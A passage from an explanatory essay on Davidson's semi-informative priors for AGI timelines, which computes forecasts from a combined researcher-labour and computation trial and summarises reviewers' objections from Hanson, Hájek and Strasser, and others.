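where L is research labour, C is computation, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each matters. He leaves open how to choose the first-trial probability for it.

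His other assumptions already determine much of the answer. In orders of magnitude, growth of the joint quantity is α times the growth of labour plus (1 − α) times the growth of computation. With X = 5, one doubling of researcher-years is worth five doublings of computation, so α is five times 1 − α, which makes it 5/6. From the end of 2026, labour has H = 3.2 and F = 0.45 if the number of researchers grows by 11% a year. The largest run has H = 21.2 and F = 7.0, so the joint quantity has H = 6.2 and F = 1.5.

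B depends on how many researchers and how much computation an ordinary field would have had. If its researchers grew by 4.3% a year and its computation doubled five times for each doubling of researcher-years, B is 9.1 and the ten-year probability is 9.2%. If it had more researchers each year but its computation did not grow, B is 4.6 and the probability is 12.6%. The second assumption fits many of the older fields in Davidson's comparison, which did most of their work before computers were common. The first fits recent science better, so the answer probably lies between the two.

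The joint trial removes the need to choose weights for two separate definitions, and it counts research effort only once as long as C is in physical operations. But it assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu's estimates, 2.58 and −0.10, fall on either side of 1. If the true value is near zero, the scarcer input would limit progress, and fast growth in computation would count for much less than it does in the joint trial.

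### What the reviewers objected to

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Davidson's report before publication. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by criticizing mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, where readers have to dig for them. The criticism fits the compute estimate. The 1/300, the 4.3% and the X of 5 come from three separate arguments, and readers have to combine them to find that the probability of AGI reaches 50% only after 27.3 orders of magnitude.

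Another objection is that AI research is not a series of independent trials with the same chance of success. In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson argues that models with several required steps give results within a factor of two of the simple model's after a few decades. He also argues that the trials aren't necessary, because they are only a convenient way to generate a probability distribution over the total input AGI needs, and a forecaster can start directly from such a distribution.

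This also answers a reader who objected, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the Epoch AI summary, that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. For the compute series, nobody needs to identify the first trial, because B can be read as the growth at which the forecaster, at the start date, would have given even odds of AGI. The choice of series still matters just as much, because it sets the scale over which the forecaster spreads that belief. For example, a distribution that is smooth over orders of magnitude of computation isn't smooth over years if the growth of computation speeds up.

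Hájek and Strasser linked the number of virtual successes to the past projects that a forecaster compares with AGI. If those projects were all about equally hard, the forecaster can be confident about the difficulty of AGI and should use more virtual successes. If their difficulty varied a great deal, the forecaster should use fewer. The comparisons behind the 1/300 figure range from mathematical conjectures to technologies that changed all of working life, which favours a low number of virtual successes.

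One reviewer was uncomfortable with representing the uncertainty by a single probability measure. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias will both give heads a 50% probability, even though their states of knowledge are very different. Davidson's framework does distinguish them by how fast their estimates change after further tosses. His weighted average of several definitions goes somewhat further, but it still produces one number. A forecaster who accepted the criticism would keep the definitions separate and report that the probability of AGI within ten years of the end of 2026 is 2.6% with calendar years, 5.0% with researcher-years and 12.6% with the largest run, without claiming to know how much weight each deserves.
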